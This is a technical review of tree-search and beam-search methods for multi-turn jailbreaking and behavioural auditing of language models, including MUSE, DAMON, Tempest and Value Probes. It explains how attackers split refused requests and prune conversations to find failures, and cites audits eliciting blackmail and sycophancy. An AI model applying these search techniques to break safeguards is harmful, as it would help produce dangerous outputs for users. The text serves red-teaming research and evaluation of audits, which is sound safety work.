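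The highest success rates are weak evidence about the value of tree search, though. Mistral Large 3 received only 115 messages over 100 goals. Every goal takes at least one message, and a goal whose first message fails takes at least two, so at least 85 of the goals must have succeeded on the first message. Choosing between branches contributed nothing to those results. The attacker still made 663 calls in the runs against this target, nearly six times as many as the target received. A beam search that writes its opening messages in a batch generates all of them even if the first one works.

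On the most resistant models, the search may have stopped too early. Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of Kimi K2 that reasons at length before it answers, had the lowest attack success rate, 42%, but received only a third as many calls per goal as the two GPT-OSS models. Even if the 42 successful searches had used no calls, the 58 failed ones would have averaged at most 48. The pruning rule is one possible reason. If a target refuses firmly in every branch, all the branches score low, and a rule that removes low-scoring branches can end the search well before the turn limit. The attack success rate on the standard Kimi K2 was 97%, and Young attributes the difference to the longer reasoning. That may be right, but because the search could stop early, a more persistent attacker might have succeeded on more goals.

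Young's search used DeepSeek V3.1 as both attacker and judge, and the model was also one of the ten targets. Young describes it as comparable to the original's GPT-4 attacker, but Zhou doesn't name GPT-4 as the attacker. Young's search kept up to six branches per goal, compared with five in the original, and had a setting that allowed up to twelve to be active.

Using the attacker, DeepSeek, as its own judge could inflate the success rates. To check this, Young had Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, judge 500 of the conversations. The two judges agreed on 78.8% of them. DeepSeek labelled 74 conversations harmful that Llama Guard labelled safe, and the reverse happened in 32. Young calls DeepSeek's judgements conservative, but labelling more conversations harmful raises the success rate, and Young accepts that the reported rates may be slightly too high.

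The study also doesn't show how many turns the successful conversations took. It reports averages of up to 22.7 "turns to jailbreak", which exceeds the limit of five turns. For nine of the ten models, the reported average equals the number of stored target replies divided by 100 goals. The average therefore seems to combine replies from several branches and include goals on which the attack failed. A high average indicates that the search stored many replies, not that the attack succeeded late in a long conversation.

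The replication shows that Tempest's attacks still work on many newer targets. But Young ran no restarts against these ten models, so it is unclear whether the same attacker would have done as well by opening new conversations.

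## How does Monte Carlo tree search choose which conversation to continue?

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps every conversation it has started and chooses which one to continue before each new attempt, whereas beam search never returns to a conversation it has dropped. The method dates from 2006 and is best known from programs that play Go. "Monte Carlo" refers to the random trials the search uses to estimate how good a position is, in which it plays forward from that position and records how the game ends.

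### One iteration and the UCT rule

The search repeats four steps, which *Task-Aware LLM Council with Adaptive Decision Pathways for Decision Support* (2026) describes in general terms. In red-teaming, the steps work as follows.

1. **Selection.** Starting from the opening set-up, the search moves down the tree, picking one child at each node, until it reaches a node that it can extend.
2. **Expansion.** The attacker writes a new message from there and the target replies. The longer conversation joins the tree as a new node.
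3. **Simulation.** The attacker and target play the conversation forward from the new node to see how it ends. This is a *rollout*, and its turns usually don't become nodes.
4. **Backing up the result.** The search adds the rollout's score to the record of the new node and of every node above it. Each node stores how many visits it has had and their mean score.

The selection step usually follows a rule called UCT (upper confidence bounds for trees). *SYMPHONY* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, gives it in this form:

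UCT = mean value + c × √(ln N_parent / N_child)

N_parent and N_child count the visits to the parent and the child. The mean value is higher for children that have done well so far. The other term is higher for children with few visits, and it grows slowly while the search visits their siblings. The constant c sets the weight of this exploration term. At each node, the search moves to the child with the highest total.

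Suppose a node has had ten visits and has three children.

| Child | Visits | Mean score | UCT with c = 1 | UCT with c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.62 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.48 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1.52 | 0.30 |

With c = 1, the search picks C even though C's only rollout scored 0, because one rollout is weak evidence. If the next rollout from C also scores 0, C's total falls to 1.10 and the search moves to B. If it scores 1, C's total rises to 1.60 and the search stays there. With c = 0.2, the search picks A, which has the highest average score.

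A beam search of width two that ranked these children by mean score would keep A and B and delete C. UCT never deletes C, and C's exploration term grows until the search selects C again, but that can take more rollouts than any realistic budget allows. If c = 0.2 and A's mean stays at 0.5, the search won't return to C until the parent has had more than 500 visits. In a search with a few dozen rollouts, a low c therefore has much the same effect as pruning.

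### Actions, lookahead and rewards in three searches

Three papers from 2025 apply MCTS to whole conversations to find jailbreaks. *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) pairs an attack with a defence, while *DAMON* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents only an attack. *LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses its search to produce training data for a moderation model, and tests targets that accept images as well as text.

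| | MUSE | DAMON | LLaVAShield's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | A type of conversational move, which the attacker turns into a message | A way to split a refused request into up to five smaller ones | The next message, with or without images |
| Lookahead | Until success or the five-turn limit | Through all the requests still waiting | A fixed number of further turns |
| Score backed up | 1 for success, 0 otherwise | A harmfulness rating from 1 to 5 | The last judge score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
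| Budget | A fixed number of simulations | At most ten iterations | The same settings for every target |

One action in DAMON can add several turns to the conversation. Each node stores the conversation so far and a list of requests the target has refused. To expand a node, the attacker takes the first refused request and splits it in several ways, and each split becomes a child. The search then runs every child to the end of its list.

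### MUSE rewards only success

To test for failure, MUSE sends the target the original harmful question after each simulated turn, with the conversation so far as context, and judges the answer. It leaves that answer out of the conversation, so a refusal at turn two can't make the target more likely to refuse at turn three. This adds one target call per simulated turn, so a five-turn rollout can take ten calls instead of five.

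On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, MUSE succeeded on an average of 37.8% of goals across five target models, ranging from 6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. Asking the harmful question on its own succeeded on 3.1%. The best multi-turn baseline, ActorAttack, which plans several lines of questions in advance and doesn't use tree search, succeeded on 20.9%.

UCT's preference for promising branches probably did not contribute to this lead. A goal counts as a success once any rollout succeeds. Until then, every rollout scores 0, so every child has a mean of 0 and UCT picks whichever has had the fewest visits, whatever the value of c. MUSE may still gain from trying its different types of move evenly. Yan and colleagues also use its node averages after the search to pick risky turns for safety training.

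The reported call counts also suggest that many searches ended early. Successful attacks on Llama-3-70B took an average of 5.15 model calls. If that count includes both target calls at each turn, at least two-thirds of the successes came in the first rollout, when the search had no results to compare. The averages leave out failed searches. If they included them, the 26.08 calls per success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would work out to fewer than two calls per goal, which isn't enough for one turn. Yan and colleagues don't include the number of simulations in their list of settings, so it's unclear how many calls a failed search takes.

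The choice of attacker model may also explain the lead over ActorAttack. MUSE used Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, a model without the usual refusal training, while the baselines used GPT-4o. When Yan and colleagues replaced MUSE's attacker with an uncensored 7-billion-parameter model, MUSE's success rate against Llama-3-8B on JailbreakBench fell from 22.2% to 15.4%. Their ablation removed one type of move at a time, which lowered success on HarmBench by about five to seven points. It did not test replacing UCT with a random choice.

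*COMPASS* (2026) applies the same four steps to search agents, which look up information before they answer. It addresses the lack of early guidance more directly by having a language model estimate the value of each candidate action when the action joins the tree, so the search can rank actions before any attack succeeds.

### Most of DAMON's successes need only one round

DAMON's ratings from 1 to 5 can distinguish a near miss from a flat refusal, so UCT can use them to choose between conversations before any has succeeded. Only a rating of 5 counts as a jailbreak, and the search stops when it finds one.

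In an ablation, Zhang, Yin and colleagues limited the search to one round to measure how much the later rounds add. The search then splits the original request in several ways, plays out each version and stops. UCT is not needed because there is only one node to expand. Averaged over five targets on HarmBench, the single-round search succeeded on 77.2% of requests, compared with 86.0% for the full search. The difference was largest on GPT-4o, where the rate rose from 68.5% to 84.0% with the full search.

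These gains come from both UCT and extra conversations. A related ablation samples six candidates per split, which suggests that a normal round also plays out six conversations. If so, the full search can use up to 60 conversations, while the single round uses only six. A fairer control would use the other 54 to try new ways of splitting the original request.

DAMON's lead over ActorAttack depends on the set of requests. It averages 29 percentage points on AdvBench, 9 on MaliciousInstruct and 4.5 on HarmBench. With GPT-4o as the target on HarmBench, ActorAttack was half a point ahead. ActorAttack also had a much smaller budget, limited to three lines of up to five messages, or about 15 target calls per request. DAMON's lead over TAP is larger, at 41 points on HarmBench, but TAP used the older Vicuna-13B as its attacker, while DAMON used DeepSeek-V3.

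Zhang, Yin and colleagues also report that DAMON needs fewer than ten attempts on average. An attempt is a whole conversation in DAMON but a single message in TAP. If a round has six conversations, an average below ten means a typical search ended in its first or second round.

DAMON sets the exploration constant to 1, which would give exploration a lot of weight if scores ran from 0 to 1. But its formulas suggest that the search uses its ratings without rescaling them. If so, the scores span four points, and a constant of 1 has the same effect as c = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that value, the search would pick A in the example with children A, B and C.

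DAMON also prunes a node permanently if the target answers every request on the node's list without refusing but the conversation still isn't a jailbreak. The rationale is that the requests have probably drifted too far from the original goal. This saves calls when it is right, but it can also cut off a conversation in which the target has become steadily more cooperative and might have been jailbroken a few turns later.

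### The same baseline at 19.5% and 84.5%

The success rates in these papers aren't comparable. Both MUSE and DAMON include ActorAttack as a baseline on HarmBench with GPT-4o as the target. Yan and colleagues measured its success rate at 19.5%, and Zhang, Yin and colleagues measured it at 84.5%. On Llama-3-8B, the figures are 14% and 79%. These gaps are larger than the lead either paper reports over ActorAttack on the same requests.

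The lower figures may be partly due to what each judge scores. DAMON's judge scores a complete conversation, in which several partial answers can add up to a harmful one, while MUSE's judge scores a single answer to the original question. A stricter threshold doesn't explain the lower figures, because DAMON has the stricter one, counting only the highest harmfulness rating.

Huang and colleagues report even higher rates. Their search found an unsafe conversation for 51.67% of tasks on GPT-5-mini, 73.77% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 90% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 98.21% on GPT-4o. The test had 60 tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 60 gives 73.77% or 98.21%, so at least these two rates must use a different number of tasks. Because the rates compare targets under the same search, they show that it finds failures in several models, but not whether another method would have found as many.

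### There is no complete list of user turns

UCT divides by each child's visit count, which is zero for an unvisited child, so the usual convention is to try every child once before comparing them. Go has 361 possible opening moves, but a tester can send any message, so the search would keep trying new openings and never get past the first turn.

The three searches avoid this by limiting the number of children. MUSE draws its moves from a list that it prepares for each goal, DAMON has a few ways to split a request, and LLaVAShield's search sets a maximum number of children per node. A fixed limit can be too low, because the search can't try a new message at a node whose children are all poor. It can also be too high, because the search uses calls to create the remaining children even when one is excellent. Progressive widening, an older remedy, lets a node have more children as its visits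 increase.

*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue et al., 2025) proposes adaptive-branching search (AB-MCTS), which treats "write a new child" as one more option at every node. UCT can't score this option because it has no visits. AB-MCTS instead uses Thompson sampling, which estimates a range of likely scores for each option, draws one score at random from each range and takes the option with the highest draw. The search therefore sometimes picks an option with an uncertain score, but picks it less often as poor results accumulate.

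One version estimates the score of an unwritten child from the scores of its siblings. If the existing children have average scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0, a new one would probably score somewhere around that range, with wide uncertainty. The other version first chooses between writing a new child and continuing with an existing one. If it continues, it then chooses which child to use.

Misaki and colleagues tested AB-MCTS on programming and machine-learning tasks, not on conversations. On competitive programming problems, they compared it with repeated sampling, which writes each program from scratch, and with standard MCTS using five children per expansion. With GPT-4o and up to 128 calls, AB-MCTS solved more problems than either method at most budgets. With DeepSeek-V3 and up to 512 calls, the methods performed about equally up to 64 calls, and AB-MCTS did better beyond that. On three machine-learning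 competitions, it generally did better than repeated sampling, though one version did slightly worse on one of them.

It is unclear whether this would carry over to red-teaming. Each node in these experiments is a complete program, so AB-MCTS can score it immediately without a rollout. An early turn in a conversation may score zero even if it leads to a failure later. Programming tests also give more consistent scores than a judge model.

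The search could also have trouble reaching deep levels of the tree. In the version that first chooses between creating a new child and continuing from an existing one, it has to choose to continue at every level to go deeper. If it did so half the time, it would get through ten levels in one attempt out of 1,024. This matters little for a program that needs two or three revisions, but it would make a failure that appears at turn ten very hard to reach.

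### One reply can misrepresent a node

In Go, the same move from the same position always leads to the same result, but a target model's replies to the same message are random. Each node stores only the reply the target happened to give.

Suppose a message draws a refusal 70% of the time and a helpful reply otherwise. If the search sends it once and stores a refusal, more visits to that node won't correct this, because every rollout from it starts after the refusal. The search would have to send the message again and store the new reply as a separate child. With three samples, the chance of getting only refusals falls from 70% to 34%, but this takes three calls instead of one.

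Rollouts from the same node also vary. If 20% of the continuations from a node end in failure, a single rollout misses them four times out of five, and three rollouts all miss them about half the time. C's mean of 0 in the earlier example is therefore weak evidence about C. UCT's exploration term is meant to allow for this uncertainty, but many of these searches end after only a few rollouts.

MUSE largely avoids random replies by running the target at a temperature of 0, where it always picks the most probable token. A tester can then repeat a conversation and expect the same result, but the search covers only one reply to each message. If the target fails in one in ten replies when it samples normally, a search at temperature 0 may never find that failure. DAMON runs its targets at a temperature of 0.8, which is closer to ordinary use but makes each score noisier.

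### Averages and maximums

UCT's use of the mean score suits a player who wants to win as often as possible, but for a tester who wants a high peak score, a low-scoring rollout does no harm beyond using up model calls. Misaki and colleagues note the same mismatch in their work, where only the best program counts. They argue that the search should still favor promising nodes, because exploration alone is unlikely to find the best result on a limited budget.

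Suppose the search has made ten rollouts from each of two conversations, D and E. The target hedges in every rollout from D, and each scores 0.4. Nine of the rollouts from E score 0 and one scores 0.8. UCT picks D because its mean score is 0.4 and E's is 0.08. But one rollout from E came much closer to a full failure, and nothing in D's rollouts suggests that D will lead to one.

Huang and colleagues add the best score found below each node to their selection rule:

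(1 − β) × mean + β × best + a × P × √N_parent / (1 + N_child)

Here β runs from 0 to 1 and sets the balance between the mean and the best score, and a plays the role of c. With β = 0.5, the first two terms total 0.40 for D and 0.44 for E. E's total is higher than D's whenever β is above about 0.44.

The maximum has its own weakness, because a judge sometimes scores a harmless reply too high. Later rollouts dilute such an error in a mean but can't lower a maximum. If a judge makes this mistake on one reply in twenty, a node with twenty scored replies has a 64% chance of containing at least one. Nodes with more visits are more likely to receive a mistaken high score, which then attracts still more visits. Mixing the mean and the maximum limits this effect while keeping some rare failures from being averaged away. Huang and colleagues used the same settings for every success rate they report,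 so their results don't show which value of β works best.

The last term can also make the search abandon a branch. P is the score of the node's own reply, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a reply with the lowest score gets no exploration bonus. If the rollout from that node also scores 0, the node's total stays at 0 however long the search spends elsewhere. The search will return to it only if the node's siblings do equally badly, whereas UCT would eventually return anyway.

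### Searches that share only the name

Some jailbreak methods use MCTS to search rewrites of a single request rather than conversations. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (Li and Song, 2027), a revised version of a 2025 preprint on training an attacker and a defender against each other, describes one such method. The method's tree is up to eight levels deep, each level is another rewrite of the request, and each search can evaluate at most 50 nodes. The target receives every rewrite "without carrying conversational context" from earlier calls. Each node is therefore a single message, as in TAP, and the search can't find path-dependent failures.

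The selection rule is close to the one in LLaVAShield's search. Because replies are random, Li and Song generate several outputs at each node so that a single unusual one doesn't decide the node's score.

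## What should decide which branch survives?

A search that prunes needs a way to rank its branches. TAP ranks each prompt by the target's reply to it, and Tempest adds up the scores of all the replies so far. Both rules use what the target has already done, but a tester choosing which conversation to continue wants to know what the target will do next. A conversation that has scored nothing so far may be the closest to a failure.

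Suppose the tester still wants the target to state that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In one branch, the target has hedged the same way three times and scored 0.4 each time. In another, the user has asked the target to stop correcting small slips, and the target has agreed. That reply contains nothing false, so the judge scores it 0. A search that ranks by current score drops the second branch, although the target may now be much more likely to let the claim pass.

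*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) makes the same distinction, separating models that check whether the current step is correct from value models, which estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. In red-teaming, a *value function* estimates how bad the target's later replies will become if the conversation continues from a node.

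Earlier red-teaming work has used this idea. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) trained functions to estimate the future value of a partly written text and used them to concentrate sampling on texts that were likely to end badly. Belaire and colleagues learned a value function over whole conversation histories, but they used it to choose the attacker's next move rather than to prune a tree.

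### How a harmless turn earns credit

Jao and Lampinen introduced Value Probes to rank the branches of a beam-search audit. A Value Probe learns to forecast from past audits in which a judge has scored every node from 0 to 1. Where each turn has a single continuation, the value of turn *t* is

V_t = r_t + 0.9 · V_{t+1}

Here r_t is the judge's score for that turn. The last turn's value is its own score, and the calculation works backwards from there.

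| Turn | What the target does | Judge's score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Agrees not to correct small slips | 0 | 0.81 |
| 6 | Chats about a holiday | 0 | 0.90 |
| 7 | Agrees that Sydney is the capital | 1 | 1.00 |

Turn 5 looks harmless but scores 0.81 because a failure follows two turns later. If the target had corrected the claim at turn 7 instead, turn 5 would have scored 0. With enough examples of both outcomes, a model can learn which early turns tend to lead to failures.

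Past audits also contain branches, so a node can have several children. Jao and Lampinen combine the children's values in two ways:

V_mean = r + 0.9 × (mean value of the children)

V_max = r + 0.9 × (highest value among the children)

If a node scores 0 and its two children have values of 0.8 and 0.2, the mean version gives it 0.45 and the maximum version 0.72. The mean estimates what will happen if the auditor continues with whatever it proposes. The maximum estimates what a search could reach by always picking the better continuation, but it can also favor a branch because of a lucky reply, since each child contains only one of the target's possible replies. In both versions, the point where the past audit abandoned a branch gets only the branch's last score, regardless of what might have followed.

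Both versions also add up scores along a conversation, as Tempest does, while the experiment measures the peak score. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, four turns that score 0.3 each have a total value of 1.03, while three turns that score 0 followed by one that scores 1 have a value of 0.73. Pruning by these values, even if they were forecast perfectly, would favor the conversation that never gets past 0.3. Using the larger of r_t and 0.9 · V_{t+1}, instead of their sum, would reverse the ranking.

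The theory of rare-event simulation describes an ideal ranking. Its splitting methods run many copies of a random process, drop the copies that seem furthest from the rare event and duplicate the others, much as a beam search does. According to *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022), the best ranking function in theory is the committor, the chance of reaching the event from the current state. The committor is usually unknown, and *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) notes that anyone who knew it would already know the probability the simulation is meant to estimate. A red-team search also has to use an approximation, but the approximation only needs to put the branches in roughly the right order.

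Rollouts can approximate it, but they use many extra target calls that a learned estimate avoids. In a search with eight candidates at each of twelve turns, playing every candidate forward once to the end would take 528 target calls on top of the 96 for the search itself.

### Reading a forecast from the target's activations

A Value Probe takes as input the target's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The probe is linear, so it multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

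Two other studies suggest why such a simple formula might work. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied six behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, in four open models that reason at length before answering. They cut each response after every sentence, sampled ten completions from that point and counted how many showed the behaviour. Linear probes trained on these counts predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not to occur, with an accuracy of 64% to 91% depending on the model and the behaviour.

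Kortukov and colleagues then trained the same kind of probe only on final answers, where the behaviour had either appeared or not. This probe was much worse at predicting the outcome from early in the reasoning, though the gap between the two probes narrowed towards the end. A probe that is good at detecting a behaviour can therefore be bad at forecasting it. However, these forecasts cover a single response, and in an audit the auditor changes the conversation at every turn.

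Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. When they pushed the activations towards "likely to succeed", the model abandoned its approach to maths problems less often. This makes it plausible that a model's activations contain a usable estimate of the likely outcome. But the direction tracks success at a task the model is trying to complete, whereas an auditor's goal is for the model to fail.

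To build a Value Probe, Jao and Lampinen average the activations at one layer of the target over the user's message and the target's reply. The target processes these with the earlier conversation in context, so the average can reflect the history too. They then fit the probe's weights to the values from past audits, without changing the target. Each behaviour and each model has its own probe. During a search, the probe gives every new node a value, and the search keeps the highest-valued nodes.

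### Five ways to run the same audit

Jao and Lampinen tested the probes on 18 behaviours, including sycophancy, blackmail and disregard for animal welfare. The targets were Google's open Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each beam search kept four branches (w = 4), tried two messages from each (k = 2) and ran for twelve turns (T = 12), which took 96 calls to the target model. They ran every method ten times on each behaviour and model size.

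Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor throughout. After the audit, it also scored every node, including pruned ones, and the highest score was the result. A bad pruning decision therefore lost whatever might have followed, but not the replies already collected.

Four of the methods were beam searches that differed only in how they chose which branches to keep. The fifth was a Petri audit, which relies on the auditor's own rollbacks. Jao and Lampinen cut off each Petri audit once the auditor and the target had each used as many tokens as in the matching beam search. Waiting for both to reach that point favors Petri.

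| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri audit with equal tokens | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random survivors | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, judge's forecast | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Beam search, mean probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, maximum probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

These are mean peak scores over the 18 behaviours, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.07 to ±0.11. The intervals are this wide mostly because some behaviours are much easier to elicit than others. Comparing two methods behaviour by behaviour removes that variation. The average paired differences are as follows.

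- **Random survivors against Petri:** random selection was ahead by 0.24 ± 0.11 at 4B, 0.15 ± 0.10 at 12B and 0.15 ± 0.11 at 27B. It won on 14 or 15 of the 18 behaviours.
- **Probes against random survivors:** both probes were ahead by between 0.06 and 0.10 at every size, and all six intervals exclude zero.
- **Judge against random survivors:** the judge was clearly ahead at 4B and 12B, but at 27B its lead was 0.04 ± 0.07, which could be chance.
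- **Probes against the judge:** no average difference was larger than 0.05. The judge beat the mean probe by 0.05 ± 0.04 at 4B, and the mean probe beat the judge by the same margin at 27B. The other four comparisons could be chance.

The probes therefore ranked branches about as well as the judge did, with far less computation. The judge was Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model than any of the targets. The search used the median of three judge forecasts for each candidate, so the judge added 3 × 96 = 288 calls to every audit. A probe adds none, because it uses activations the target already computes when it replies. Training the probes does require earlier audits with a judge score for every node, so the saving grows with the number of audits that reuse the probes.

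The mean and maximum probes performed almost identically at the two larger sizes. With only two children per node, the mean and maximum are often close, so this experiment could hardly separate them. Jao and Lampinen also suggest that a linear probe may be too simple to represent the difference, or that noise in the judge's scores may hide it.

The judge is prompted to rate how strongly it expects the behaviour in the upcoming turns. Since the probes also forecast, the experiment doesn't compare forecasts with scores of the replies so far. Choosing branches by forecast beat choosing them at random here, but a judge that scored only the replies so far might have done as well. Testing this would require one more beam search with a different question in the judge's prompt.

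### Most of the gain came with random pruning

Jao and Lampinen report in their abstract that their approach raises peak scores by roughly 50% over standard audits. Most of that gain doesn't depend on the probes. At 27B, replacing Petri with a beam search that picks its survivors at random raised the score from 0.57 to 0.72. Using a probe to pick them raised it to 0.80 or 0.81. Beam search with random pruning accounts for about two-thirds of the gain at 27B and a similar share or more at the smaller sizes. The probes improved the score by about 10% to 15% over random pruning.

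Jao and Lampinen credit the gain over Petri to the search structure, by which they mean breadth plus the re-scoring of siblings. Re-scoring can't explain the random arm's result, because that search ignores the scores when it chooses survivors. Breadth might explain it, but the methods also differ in other ways. Petri's auditor has to manage the whole audit and decide when to go back, while the beam search's auditor only proposes messages. Even when both methods use the same number of tokens, one may collect more target replies, which gives it more chances of a high peak score.

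Random pruning also doesn't keep eight separate conversations going. When four of eight candidates survive at random, any two candidates have a one-in-seven chance of sharing a parent. Over twelve turns these chances add up, and two conversations that reach the last turn have an 82% chance of sharing at least their first turn:

1 − (6/7)¹¹ = 0.82

This shared history is a disadvantage when the search picks survivors at random. Suppose half of all first turns lead nowhere, and each continuation from the other half has a 40% chance of ending in a failure. Two continuations from separate first turns find at least one failure 36% of the time. Two continuations from the same first turn find one 32% of the time, because a bad first turn rules out both. Sharing a first turn helps when the search selects branches by how good their starts are, which random pruning doesn't do.

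### Eight fresh conversations are missing

Each beam search makes 96 target calls, which is enough to run eight fresh twelve-turn conversations instead. None of the five methods includes this test. It would use the same auditor and judge, start every conversation from the same scenario and take the highest of the eight scores.

A Petri audit can't substitute for independent restarts, because the auditor's memory still contains the branches it has abandoned. Meridian Labs' *Auditor Tools* includes a command that wipes the target's history and restarts the conversation, but the command doesn't clear the auditor's memory.

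Eight fresh conversations should probably do at least as well as the random arm if the auditor writes each candidate message independently. Both a randomly pruned beam search and eight fresh conversations produce eight replies at every turn, and each reply is equally likely to be bad in both. They differ only in that the beam search's replies share history, which lowers its chance of finding at least one failure. Fresh conversations would then score 0.72 or more at 27B, and the probes' advantage over them would be at most 0.08 to 0.09. The independence assumption fails if the auditor writes its two candidates together and deliberately makes them different, because that would give the beam search extra variety.

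*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B for encouragement of self-harm, using 100 scenarios and three-turn conversations. Running eight fresh conversations per scenario instead of one, and keeping only the highest-scoring, raised the mean score from 23.5% to 51.0% of the maximum. When the auditor could also use the earlier conversations and their scores to plan the next one, the mean rose to 66.2% with the same computing time.

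Skapars and Manino also tried a beam search over the text of the target's replies, ranked by a judge. It scored 51.3% with the same computing time, no better than eight fresh conversations. That search branched within replies, not between turns, and these figures come from one small model and one behaviour. They show that a single attempt can be a weak baseline, but they can't be used to predict what restarts would score against Gemma 3.

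A search that prunes also depends on good early forecasts. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared tree searches with eight independent attempts on 23 sets of maths problems. Choosing the attempt with the highest final score gave 72.7% accuracy, compared with about 72% for beam search and 71.2% for Monte Carlo tree search. These differences could be due to chance, but the tree searches generated far more text.

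Cinquin and colleagues attribute this to the scoring model. Near the end of a solution, its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with whether the answer was correct, but ten steps earlier the correlation was only about 0.37. A tree search relies on those early scores whenever it prunes, while independent attempts need a score only at the end. Value Probes did improve on random selection, so their forecasts must contain useful information, but it is still unknown whether that information is enough to beat eight restarts.

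### From a small model to larger ones

A well-behaved target rarely fails, so its own audits contain few examples for training a probe. Jao and Lampinen therefore tried training probes on audits of a weaker model, Gemma 3 4B. They ran the conversations from those audits through a larger model and recorded its activations. The probe learned to predict the judge's scores for the 4B model from these activations, and was then used to rank branches in new audits of the larger model.

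On Gemma 3 12B and 27B, the average scores of these transferred probes were within about 0.01 of those of probes trained on the larger models' own audits. On Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, both transferred probes scored 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random selection, and each beat random selection on 15 of the 18 behaviours. A different judge scored the Gemma 4 audits, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Jao and Lampinen also didn't run a Petri audit on Gemma 4 or train a probe on its own conversations.

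A transferred probe works as well as one trained on the target's own replies, so a developer could prepare probes for a new model before auditing it. The probes may mostly be detecting features of the conversation that any capable model would represent, such as the user's persistence or a change of subject. Training a probe on an unrelated model's activations, given the same text, would help to test this. If that probe ranked branches equally well, the target's internal state would not be essential for ranking them.

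The method's main practical limit is that it needs activations. Developers can read them from their own models, and anyone can read them from a model with public weights, but an outside tester who can only exchange messages with a model can't. Such a tester might get around this by running the closed model's conversations through an open model, though Jao and Lampinen don't try it.

Probes can also learn to detect something other than the intended behaviour. In earlier experiments, Jao and Lampinen trained probes to tell conversations that showed a behaviour from matched ones that didn't. They produced the matched conversations in four ways, which gave four kinds of probe. Two of these scored 0.94 on new examples made the same way as their training examples, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On examples made in the other ways, they averaged 0.51 and 0.43. They had apparently learned signs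 of how the examples were made, such as length or writing style. Mixing examples from all four methods raised the average to 0.72. Jao and Lampinen describe further checks for information about the test leaking into the scores.

Every target in these experiments is a Gemma model, so the results may not hold for other families. Jao and Lampinen also used only one layer per model, one way of averaging the activations and one discount factor, 0.9. With a lower discount factor, a failure many turns away would add less to the value of an early turn, so the choice of factor could matter more in audits longer than these twelve-turn ones.

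## What does each method spend, and how can spending be compared?

Red-teaming papers usually measure a search's resource use in calls to the target model, and the search's settings determine the maximum number of calls. R independent restarts of T turns make R × T calls. A beam search makes about w × k × T calls, because each of its w branches tries k continuations at every turn. Monte Carlo tree search makes up to N × T calls, where N is the number of simulations.

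| Method | Largest number of target calls | Settings that allow 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent restarts | R × T | 8 conversations of 12 turns |
| Beam search | w × k × T | Width 4, 2 candidates per branch, 12 turns |
| Monte Carlo tree search | N × T | 8 simulations of up to 12 turns |
| Monte Carlo tree search with a test question after every turn | 2 × N × T | 4 simulations of up to 12 turns |

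The beam search formula is approximate because the first few turns can take fewer calls than later ones. Jao and Lampinen count eight calls at every turn, which gives 96. A search that starts from one opening set-up and tries two candidates per branch would make two calls at the first turn, four at the second and eight from the third onwards, or 86 in total.

The Monte Carlo figure is a looser limit because a simulation that continues from the end of turn 9 needs only three new replies. The last row covers searches like MUSE, which sends the target the original harmful question after each simulated turn.

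### Attacker and judge calls

Young's Tempest runs made one judge call and slightly more than one attacker call for every target call, so each target reply took about three model calls.

The ratio can be higher. If the auditor writes each candidate in a separate call, Jao and Lampinen's judge-ranked beam search takes 576 model calls: 96 each for the target, the auditor and the final scoring, and 288 for ranking. Replacing the ranking judge with a probe removes the ranking calls and leaves 288. Eight restarts with one judge call per finished conversation would take 200 calls. The token match with Petri did not count the 288 ranking calls.

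A filter can raise the number of attacker calls. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) allowed TAP at most 20 target calls per request. TAP averaged about 50 attacker calls across five targets, probably because its topic filter deletes many prompts before the target receives them. Of the 11 published single-message attacks they compared, none that used an attacker model kept both attacker calls and target calls low.

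He and colleagues still recommend target calls as the main budget. Every method makes them, testers can count them, and providers limit and monitor them. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, prefer to measure computation. A model with N parameters needs roughly 2NL arithmetic operations to process L tokens, so one step of an attack costs about

2·N_target·L_target + 2·N_judge·L_judge + 2·N_attacker·L_attacker

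In the paper's experiments, the target's replies averaged 180 to 320 tokens, and the judge's input averaged about 2,000. A judge the same size as the target would then do at least five times as much computation. The 2,000 figure may be too high, though, because one of the paper's reported totals is smaller than a single judge call of that length would need. The paper also sets L_target to the length of the reply alone, which would leave out most of the target's work in a long conversation.

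The two measures can rank attacks differently. On Tulu3-DPO, an open model with 8 billion parameters, PAIR succeeded on 75% of requests within ten target calls, while an attack that fills in fixed templates succeeded on 67%. But PAIR needed 79.9 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate, while the template attack needed 40.9 trillion.

### When every call rereads the conversation

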